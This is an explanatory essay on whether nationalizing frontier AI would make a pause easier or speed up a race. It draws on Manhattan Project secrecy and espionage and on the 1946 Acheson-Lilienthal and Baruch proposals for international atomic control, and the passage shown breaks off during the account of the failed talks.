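# Does nuclear history show that state control restrains or accelerates dangerous technology?

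## Why the debate over nationalizing AI turns to nuclear history

Private companies build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves whether to train a stronger model and when to release it. Under nationalization, the government would own or directly command the developers. Regulation is a weaker form of state involvement that sets rules for the companies but leaves them in charge. People who worry about where AI is heading disagree about whether nationalization would help. Much of their disagreement is about whether putting all of a country's frontier AI under a single government would make development easier to stop or speed it up.

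The United States has never nationalized AI, so people look for evidence elsewhere, most often to the atomic bomb. The US government built the bomb in a secret wartime program, the Manhattan Project. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and when that failed it spent decades in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Some people conclude from this history that a state can keep a dangerous technology under one authority, while others conclude that states will race each other to develop it.

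The comparison reached the US government in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level cognitive abilities. The commission wanted to speed up development so that the United States would have AGI before China.

### From a contract dispute to public stakes

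A government takeover began to look less hypothetical in early 2026. Anthropic's contract with the US military ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Evans (2026), a technology analyst, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared these limits unacceptable and threatened a range of legal measures to remove them, including a takeover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the limits, and the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk.

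The courts have split over that label. In August a federal judge in California found it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and barring them from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

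The two sides were fighting over how the military could use existing models, and neither proposed to halt development, but commentators still drew the nuclear comparison. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported that Phillip Torrone, managing director of the electronics company Adafruit, had likened Anthropic to the Manhattan Project scientists who tried to set conditions on the bomb's use. A commentator whom the economist Tyler Cowen quoted on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), blamed the industry's own rhetoric, arguing that the Defense Department had come to believe it after years of hearing that AI was like nuclear weapons "but times a thousand".

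Other 2026 proposals concern ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argued for a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares would give the public voting rights and board seats. President Trump said the same week that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026). By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading company, as Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

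These proposals have made little progress. The Sanders bill was still only a proposal in August, when the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah reviewed its terms in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). Trump and Altman have described a voluntary scheme, which would more likely produce non-voting stakes or a share of revenue, according to LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars on the left. Voting power matters a good deal for a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI. A government with half the votes at every large developer could perhaps order all of them to stop, but one with a passive 5 percent could not, and it would have a small financial reason to want them to continue.

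A few writers want full nationalization. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, appeal to the country's history of public investment in space and telecommunications. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, which makes the nuclear comparison central to the case.

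### The argument for a single decision point

Rival companies have trouble pausing together because all of them must agree to stop, and each has reason to fear that whichever one keeps going will win. If one authority controlled all of a country's AI development, it could order a pause without having to negotiate with anyone at home.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) briefly argue that if a US national project centralized AI development, later efforts to slow or halt domestic progress "might be simplified", since fewer developers would have to coordinate. They add that if the project's leaders concluded that their own strategy was too dangerous, the project could turn to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the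 present course, and they want an internationally coordinated halt.

Barnett and Scher's support goes no further than that. They call the national project "reckless and dangerous", and they say the same of two alternatives: leaving AI to companies under light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. In their ratings of the four scenarios below, "loss of control" means that AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of their own goals, and "bad lock-in" covers outcomes such as a permanent authoritarian regime.

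| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they follow largely from how the scenarios are set up. The national project in the table is by definition a race for unilateral advantage. The researchers might judge a state project with another purpose differently.

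Still, the reasoning behind the "high" ratings for war and loss of control is easy to follow. Other governments could see a "Manhattan Project for AI" as a weapons program, and China might respond by racing harder or threatening sabotage. Haste would also leave less time to notice a system escaping its developers' control. The national project scores no better on that risk than private companies do, so even if having fewer developers makes a halt easier, Barnett and Scher evidently don't think that makes up for the haste.

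Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that much has to go right before a project with the power to stop would actually stop. Its leaders would need some way to recognize that their strategy had become too dangerous. Somebody would need the authority to order the change, and the people in charge might have to give up power to make it. Barnett and Scher leave these as open research questions.

### Would one project race less?

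Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss the same problem at greater length in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them, though perhaps by less than it appears, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also encourages companies that want to look responsible to publish safety research and scrutinize their rivals' systems, and a merger would remove that benefit.

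The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The most important factor is the US lead, meaning how long it would take the nearest rival to catch up with US developers. A country with a long lead can use some of that time to proceed more cautiously. Pooling all the computing power of the Western companies might speed up development and lengthen the lead, and the US could then pause for longer at the most dangerous moment.

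Forethought gives several reasons why centralizing US AI development might not lengthen the country's lead over China or make it easier to slow down. China might centralize too, in which case the lead would stay the same or shrink. It might also try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan to slow the US down. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could offset the gain from pooled computing power. And if beating China was part of the reason for founding the project, its leaders might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead.

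This last point is the most direct answer to the single-decision-point argument. On this view, one authority could give the order, but an authority created to win a race probably wouldn't want to.

Hadshar and Davidson call centralization "probably net bad" but stress how unsure they are. Concentration of power tips them against it. A single project would have no domestic competitor able to expose its abuses, and it would sit close to the government, which raises the risk of a coup. In the body of the analysis they call the effect on US-China racing unclear, but in their closing best guess they say racing would probably get worse.

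### Skeptics with opposite fears

Adam Thierer is also skeptical of nationalization, but for different reasons. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he objects to both "hard" nationalization (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships). He sees markets as a way to discover what works, because many firms try things and some of them fail. He argues that officials who co-owned the firms would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and the field would stagnate. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

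Cowen has worried for years about government slowing down AI. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause, Cowen (2023) replied in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* that a slowdown would politicize AI development, harm national security and could drive talent out of innovative companies. He thought that once politicians were involved, the delay might never end. His March 2026 column for The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", ran under a warning that America's enemies would not slow down even if its government did. He also thinks the federal government is too slow to regulate AI. On Marginal Revolution he pointed out that a law passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date, because few outsiders then worried about autonomous AI agents.

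Cowen worries about state power as well as innovation. Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) reproduces the end of his Free Press column, in which he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and cites the Vietnam War as an example of what the US can do. That is close to Forethought's fear of concentrated power. Still, he favors permanent but limited government interference as a way to prevent nationalization, because a government that feels it has no say "will lunge and take over the whole thing".

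Thierer complains that officials would make AI development slow and unadventurous, but a pause advocate could see that as a reason to nationalize. Barnett and Scher list bureaucracy among the things that might make a national project less likely to race. So people who agree that nationalization would be a mistake predict opposite effects on speed, and their objections can't simply be combined. Both predictions could come true if a state project pushed hard for the one capability its sponsors want while civilian uses stalled.

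### What a nuclear precedent can prove

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for governing AI. It also collects the standard objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose, with uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Critics add that AI changes quickly and that experts disagree about its dangers, whereas nobody disputed the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima.

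For the question of nationalization, the most awkward difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that the US government had no atomic bomb industry to take over in 1942. It created one. Nuclear history is therefore much better evidence of how a state behaves once it controls a dangerous technology than of what happens when a state seizes one from companies that already have investors and a great many customers.

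AI's digital form and wide range of uses make it harder to halt than the production of nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that takes large industrial plants to produce, so a government that closes the plants cuts off the supply. A trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Several of the works in Hatz's review treat advanced computer chips as the nearest equivalent to uranium, but chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find. And because AI is general-purpose, a halt would deprive businesses and consumers of useful tools, which a halt to bomb production would not have done.

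Hatz accepts that the differences are real but argues that scholars can still learn from finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Scholars who tried to design an equivalent for AI learned mainly why inspecting software is so much harder. She also argues that nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states, and that it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

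This is a reasonable but modest defense of studying the history, since none of the uses Hatz describes would predict what state control would do to AI. Her selection also somewhat favors the analogy, because she left out works that discussed it but didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or didn't recommend anything for AI. That rule would exclude a critic who thinks there is no lesson to draw. She does report the most basic limitation, which several of the scholars she reviewed raise themselves. The atomic bomb was invented once, and nobody can rerun the 1940s with private firms in charge. A single case can show that something is possible or disprove a claim that it always happens, but it can't show how likely it is.

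Much of the confusion in arguments from the bomb comes from treating three separate questions as one.

The evidence will be weakest on whether state control changed the speed of nuclear development, because any answer depends on a guess about how quickly the work would have gone without the state. Thierer and Cowen's arguments also depend more on this question than on any other.

Whether state control made it possible to stop nuclear weapons development depends on who held authority at the time and how much of the work their order would have ended. A US president, for example, could close American laboratories but not Soviet ones.

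**Did anyone use that possibility?** The answer depends on what the people with authority knew, what they wanted, and whether they ever seriously considered a halt. Forethought's worry about a project founded to beat a rival is relevant here. The Manhattan Project is a fair test of that worry because it began partly out of fear of a German bomb, and Germany surrendered before the American bomb was ready.

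## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945: wartime speed and stolen secrets

Before any government took an interest in atomic bombs, a few physicists tried to keep the idea from spreading. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, realized in 1933 that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could do the same to other atoms. Such a chain reaction might release enough energy for a bomb. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In December 1938 chemists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, and a chain reaction began to look achievable. Szilard, who had moved to New York, feared that German scientists would see this too.

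### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

A chain reaction would work only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons. In early 1939 two groups were trying to measure that number, one at Columbia University, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Szilard wanted neither group to publish its results. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In March, Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who agreed to hold back the Columbia papers.

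Under their plan, physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised to support the plan, but Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed published discoveries to raise money for nuclear power research. He also doubted that everyone would honor a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. On April 22, 1939, *Nature* published his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

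The second attempt, in 1940, went better. Szilard asked the US government's new Uranium Committee to organize censorship, but an admiral at one of its rare meetings suggested that the scientists do it themselves, and they did. Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could help run a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on how a reactor could make the element now called plutonium. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published about it.

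The graphite result may have mattered most. German researchers measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and had to rely on heavy water, a rare substance that came mainly from a Norwegian plant the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But publishing the result might not have corrected the German error. Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

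Katja Grace studied Szilard as a possible model for people trying to reduce risks from AI. MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, summarized her conclusions in *New report* (2015). She concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

In 1939, several independent groups had to trust one another to stay silent, and one refusal was enough to end the scheme. That looks a lot like the problem that makes a single decision-maker attractive, but the group that refused was in Paris, so a US authority couldn't have ordered it to stay silent. Physicists inside the United States eventually kept silent without any government order.

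### Three slow years and three fast ones

Szilard also wanted the US to move faster than Germany. He and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee in response. By Ord's figures, the US government spent about $15 million on the bomb over the next three years, less than 1% of what it spent in the three years after that.

The American committee was slow even when it had good reason to hurry. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and sent its report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, the American committee's chairman, filed the report without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, then recruited the physicist Ernest Lawrence to press for a bigger effort. This period gives some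 support to Adam Thierer's complaint that officials would slow AI down.

Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service comparison *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). The Army Corps of Engineers took over the project, and General Leslie Groves became its head in September 1942, with top priority for scarce materials. The first test was in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, less than three years after Groves took charge.

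The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion through 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year, the project took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product and 1 percent of federal spending. In June 1944 it employed around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand. Most of the money went into the plants that made fissile material, and only 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. Groves tried several ways of making fissile material at once because he worried more about time than money.

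Very few people could have stopped the Manhattan Project. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, warned that defending the budget before Congress would ruin the project's secrecy, so Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes that fewer than a dozen people had any say over wartime policy on the bomb. In February 1944 a few congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls a "blank check", without learning much about what they were paying for. Roosevelt could have ended the American effort with one order, but because of the secrecy, almost no one who might have urged him to do so knew about it.

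The project's leaders once treated a danger as a possible reason to stop. In the summer of 1942 Teller suggested that a bomb's heat might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. Further calculations convinced the group that the reaction couldn't happen, though Ord notes that secrecy prevented any outside review. So even people in a race seriously considered stopping when the danger was immediate, would have killed them too, and was one they could check with physics.

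### Why Germany did not race

The German state also ran its country's nuclear project, and it had a head start. The army's weapons office began secret research in April 1939, months before Einstein's letter. In April 1942 German physicists built a prototype reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Money wasn't an absolute barrier, since according to Ord, Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the US did on the Manhattan Project.

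In 1942 German leaders expected a bomb to take several years, too long to affect the war, and their physicists did not press for a large program. Research continued but never received industrial priority. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of setting the earth on fire. That fear may have contributed to the project's low priority, but timing and resources seem to have mattered far more.

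State control can't by itself explain the Manhattan Project's speed. Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan also had government programs, and none built a bomb before the war ended. The American work is even better evidence, because it sped up under the same government and president. The government already directed the work in 1940. By late 1942 it had also come to believe a bomb was feasible, entered the war, and put a forceful manager in charge of an enormous budget.

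The comparison with Germany shows that a state can control nuclear research without fully committing to a bomb. But we can't tell from it which cause of full commitment mattered most, because the two countries differed in too many ways. About half of the German nuclear physicists whom other scientists cited before 1933 had emigrated, and some of them worked for the Allies. American factories were out of reach of enemy bombers. The Germans also misjudged graphite as a reactor moderator, and the MAUD report persuaded Washington that a bomb would work.

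No country tried to build a bomb privately, either. A company would have had to raise $2 billion for a weapon with no commercial market, so it is hard to imagine one finishing by 1945. State money was probably necessary to build a bomb by then, though state control alone was not enough. This does little to support the claim that a government takeover would speed up AI, because private investors are already funding it.

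### The work goes on after the German threat disappears

Fear of a German bomb had persuaded many of the scientists to join. By the summer of 1943, British scientists had concluded that Germany wouldn't get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Americans did not accept what little they heard. Groves sent a mission called Alsos into liberated Europe to find out more. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found German physicists' papers at the University of Strasbourg (HistoryNet describes the search). By the end of that month he had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum.

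The project continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and held its first test that July. By then the US planned to use the bomb against Japan, which had no serious bomb program. The bomb had begun as a deterrent to a German one, but as the investment grew, most people involved came to assume that the US would use it whether or not the enemy had one. Wellerstein calls this change "mission creep" and argues that secrecy hid it.

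One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, did leave. He had come to Los Alamos with the British team and left at the end of 1944, after learning that there was no German bomb to deter. He agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so his example could not influence them. The public learned of his motives only from an article he published in 1985. Wellerstein (2012) cautions in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the familiar story of a purely ethical departure is too simple. Rotblat thought many of the others stayed out of curiosity, wanting to see whether the bomb would work before arguing about its use.

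In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Washington a report that opposed a surprise attack on Japan and favored demonstrating the bomb first. The report also considered how an international system could control fissionable materials and verify compliance, as the CERN Courier describes. That same month, a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, reluctantly advised that no demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender.

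Szilard then organized a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh the risk of an arms race. Szilard and 69 others signed the version of July 17. According to the Nuclear Museum, another copy spread quickly at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, until the military stopped it, saying it revealed that a usable weapon existed. The petition never reached Truman.

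The report and the petition took the bomb for granted and addressed how to use it, and neither asked the government to stop building bombs. There is no sign that Roosevelt or Truman seriously considered ending the project when the German threat faded. This fits Forethought's worry that leaders of a project founded to beat a rival will find it hard to slow down. It isn't a clean test, though, because the US was still at war with Japan and its leaders hoped the bomb would make an invasion unnecessary. Sunk costs also had some influence. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

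### What the Soviet spies took

Keeping Germany in the dark was the main purpose of the project's secrecy, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* The serious spies turned out to be working for an ally. Ord's history identifies several of them, including these four:

| Spy | Position | What he gave the Soviets |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report, September 1941 |
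| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium, October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and initiator, September 1945 |
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist with the British team | Very detailed implosion design, October 1945 |

Implosion was the hardest part of the plutonium bomb. Carefully shaped explosives, called lenses, had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, while an initiator at the center supplied neutrons at the right moment.

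Groves relied on compartmentalization, telling workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. This kept most of the 125,000 from knowing what they were making. But designing the bomb required specialists who understood one another's work, and Oppenheimer let the Los Alamos scientists talk fairly freely. Fuchs could therefore learn about the whole weapon. Greenglass saw much less, but his workshop made parts for the lens experiments, so even what he needed to know for his job was valuable.

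Vetting also failed. Fuchs had begun spying in Britain before he went to Los Alamos, and the Americans relied on British clearance. Security officers investigated Oppenheimer's left-wing past at length but missed the spies in his laboratory. The spies rarely wanted money. Soviet handlers appealed to the good of the world and asked them to help a country that was then fighting Hitler.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. It was a close copy of the plutonium bomb the US had dropped on Nagasaki. The test surprised Washington. In July, the Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most likely in mid-1953.

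The United States tested its first atomic bomb four years and six weeks before the Soviet Union did. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. On those figures, the American lead would have been a little over five or six years without espionage, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

The historian Richard Rhodes favors the estimate that spying saved the Soviets about two years, mainly because it told them in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Otherwise they would probably have learned this in August 1945, when the US government published an official history of the project that described plutonium production. The Soviets also tested a better design of their own in 1951, two years after their copy of the American bomb, which supports the same estimate.

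But knowing how to build a bomb saves a country time only if it has the material. In 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needed around 50. By the end of the war the US and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet program, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the country's first plutonium production reactor by about a year. Even so, that reactor did not start until June 1948, 14 months before the first Soviet test. If the test date depended on the supply of plutonium, an earlier or later bomb design would have changed it much less than Rhodes suggests, and the US lead would have been close to four years even without the spies.

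### How people in the AI debate read the story

Some opponents of an AI race cite the German case as a warning that people can race against a rival who is not racing. The facts largely support them. Germany had no large bomb project from 1942 on, and the scientists who feared one helped build the bomb years earlier than it might otherwise have been built. A government that centralized AI development out of fear of China could make the same mistake.

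Ord is more forgiving and thinks that trying to beat Germany was reasonable given what people knew. He also thinks that better information doesn't always calm a race. If the Germans had known in 1942 how large the American effort was becoming, they would very likely have expanded theirs.

*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* (2023) argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, but probably in several countries at about the same time. It concludes that a pause in AI is unlikely to make a long-term difference. In the case of the bomb, this argument gives too little weight to how much the American project encouraged the Soviet one. Moscow expanded its program in 1942, after learning of work abroad, and again after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible. A smaller American program might well have slowed both countries.

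Ord draws his own lesson for AI from the espionage. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the US and British programs between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If ideas leaked as quickly from an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's, its rivals would be close behind and it would have little time for safety work at the end. Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also expect attempts to restrict access to AI knowledge to fail, and they worry that a secret military project would drive a race with China.

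Starting safety work early is good advice, but Ord's numbers don't quite show that the lead would vanish. The Soviets had the summary of the MAUD report within two months and still needed eight years to test a bomb, because they had to find uranium and build an industry. A country that stole an AI company's research ideas would still need enough computer chips to use them. Stealing a finished model would be much worse for the leader, because the thief could skip the training and would need only the chips to run it.

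Better security also wouldn't stop a government from overestimating its lead. The CIA's July 1949 forecast implied an American lead of about eight years, twice the real one. A government that planned to pause for half that time would have used up its entire real lead.

People who favor a government AI project reply that private companies would guard their secrets even worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading companies' security was far too weak to withstand Chinese espionage, and that only the government could provide enough protection. He expected the core research to move to a secure site under the national security establishment.

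Los Alamos can't show whether a government project protects secrets better than a private one, since there was no private bomb project to compare it with. But its fences, censorship and military command failed to protect the most important designs. Forethought points out that pooling research in a single project makes it harder to steal from but a more tempting target. Military-grade security also doesn't necessarily require nationalization. The US already imposes strict secrecy on the private companies that build its bombers, and it could regulate AI developers in a similar way without taking them over.

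## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, 1946

At the end of 1945 the US government owned every atomic bomb in the world and every plant that could make one. It had also promised to seek international control. In November the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defense against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which would study how to control the technology. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, needed a plan to put before the commission.

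Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with General Groves and Vannevar Bush among its members. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, chaired the committee's panel of five consultants. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted most of their report, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period for people who work on AI governance. After seven weeks the consultants presented *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

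### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium. Peaceful and military programs therefore look alike for most of their course, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with its material.

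Inspectors would also need to be everywhere. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 of them, and they would have to keep track of scientists as well as meters. Few talented people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the science, and they could hardly search for a type of factory they did not know existed.

The consultants thought rivalry was an even bigger problem. If each country ran its own mines and reactors, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first.

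The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, which can yield bomb material if some uranium is available to start the process. The Authority would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made fissile material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under license, such as running small research reactors and using radioactive tracers in medicine.

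If only the Authority could mine uranium, cheating would be much easier to spot, because any other uranium mine would be a violation and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The Authority's own engineers would do much of the inspecting, and they would know the technology from working with it every day. The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

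The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles across many countries, on the view that United Nations guards were unlikely to stop a powerful country from seizing the plants on its own soil. If a country did seize them, the others would have a clear warning and similar plants of their own to fall back on.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need 12 months or less. Spreading the plants among countries would therefore have brought more of them within a year of a bomb.

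The consultants were too optimistic about "denatured" fuel. Denaturing means mixing uranium or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry can't remove. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. The consultants hoped to leave about half of all atomic power to countries and companies, using denatured fuel. They admitted that denaturing could be reversed, but thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

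Less than two weeks after the report's publication, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, played down hopes for denaturing in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They warned that a country with a separation plant ready could start producing bombs within months, and that it would be unwise to count on even a year unless inspectors could be reasonably sure no such plants existed. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that did not work out. Without it, the Authority would have had to run or closely police far more of the industry.

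### An argument against national ownership

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report is a poor precedent for nationalizing AI. The consultants objected to dangerous work "by national governments (or by private organizations under their control)", so they cared little whether a state or a company ran a country's plants. They worried that rival countries would each have plants of their own.

The United States already had complete state control in 1946, and the consultants considered this part of the problem. With all the plants on American soil, other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret bomb programs of their own. The same reasoning suggests that a US government takeover of AI would not ease the rivalry with China and might worsen it. The consultants were also wary of centralization, and wanted the Authority to monopolize only what security required.

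Because the government already owned the bomb plants, Truman could offer them to an international body without first buying out any shareholders. A supporter of nationalization could fairly argue from this that a government can only hand over what it controls. But that makes nationalization useful only if the government then gives up control, and in 1946 the US government didn't.

### What Baruch changed

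Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he revised the plan before presenting it on June 14. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a very different proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | International Authority owns the ore and runs mines and plants | Authority runs the plants, with looser control of mining | Stays with each country |
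| Violations | Early warning, so that other countries can respond | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage left to negotiation | Given up once the control system works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch's most conspicuous addition was a call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto in atomic matters (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The United Nations Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto action against a country, including itself.

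Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and a veto couldn't stop the other powers from making it. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

Baruch also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after countries had agreed on a control system, set penalties and put the system into effective operation. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made much the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviets had only two cards to play, their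 secrecy about their uranium and about their scientific progress, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Baruch was only partly to blame for this. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the Authority's first job was already to survey and control raw materials worldwide. The report assured American readers that the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the plan collapsed partway through. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset. The original plan was less confrontational than Baruch's, but it too would have required the Soviets to open their country to outsiders well before the Americans disarmed.

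### The talks fail

The Soviet proposal reversed the order. Countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then work out the details of control. The United States refused to give up its bombs without a reliable way to check that nobody else was building any.

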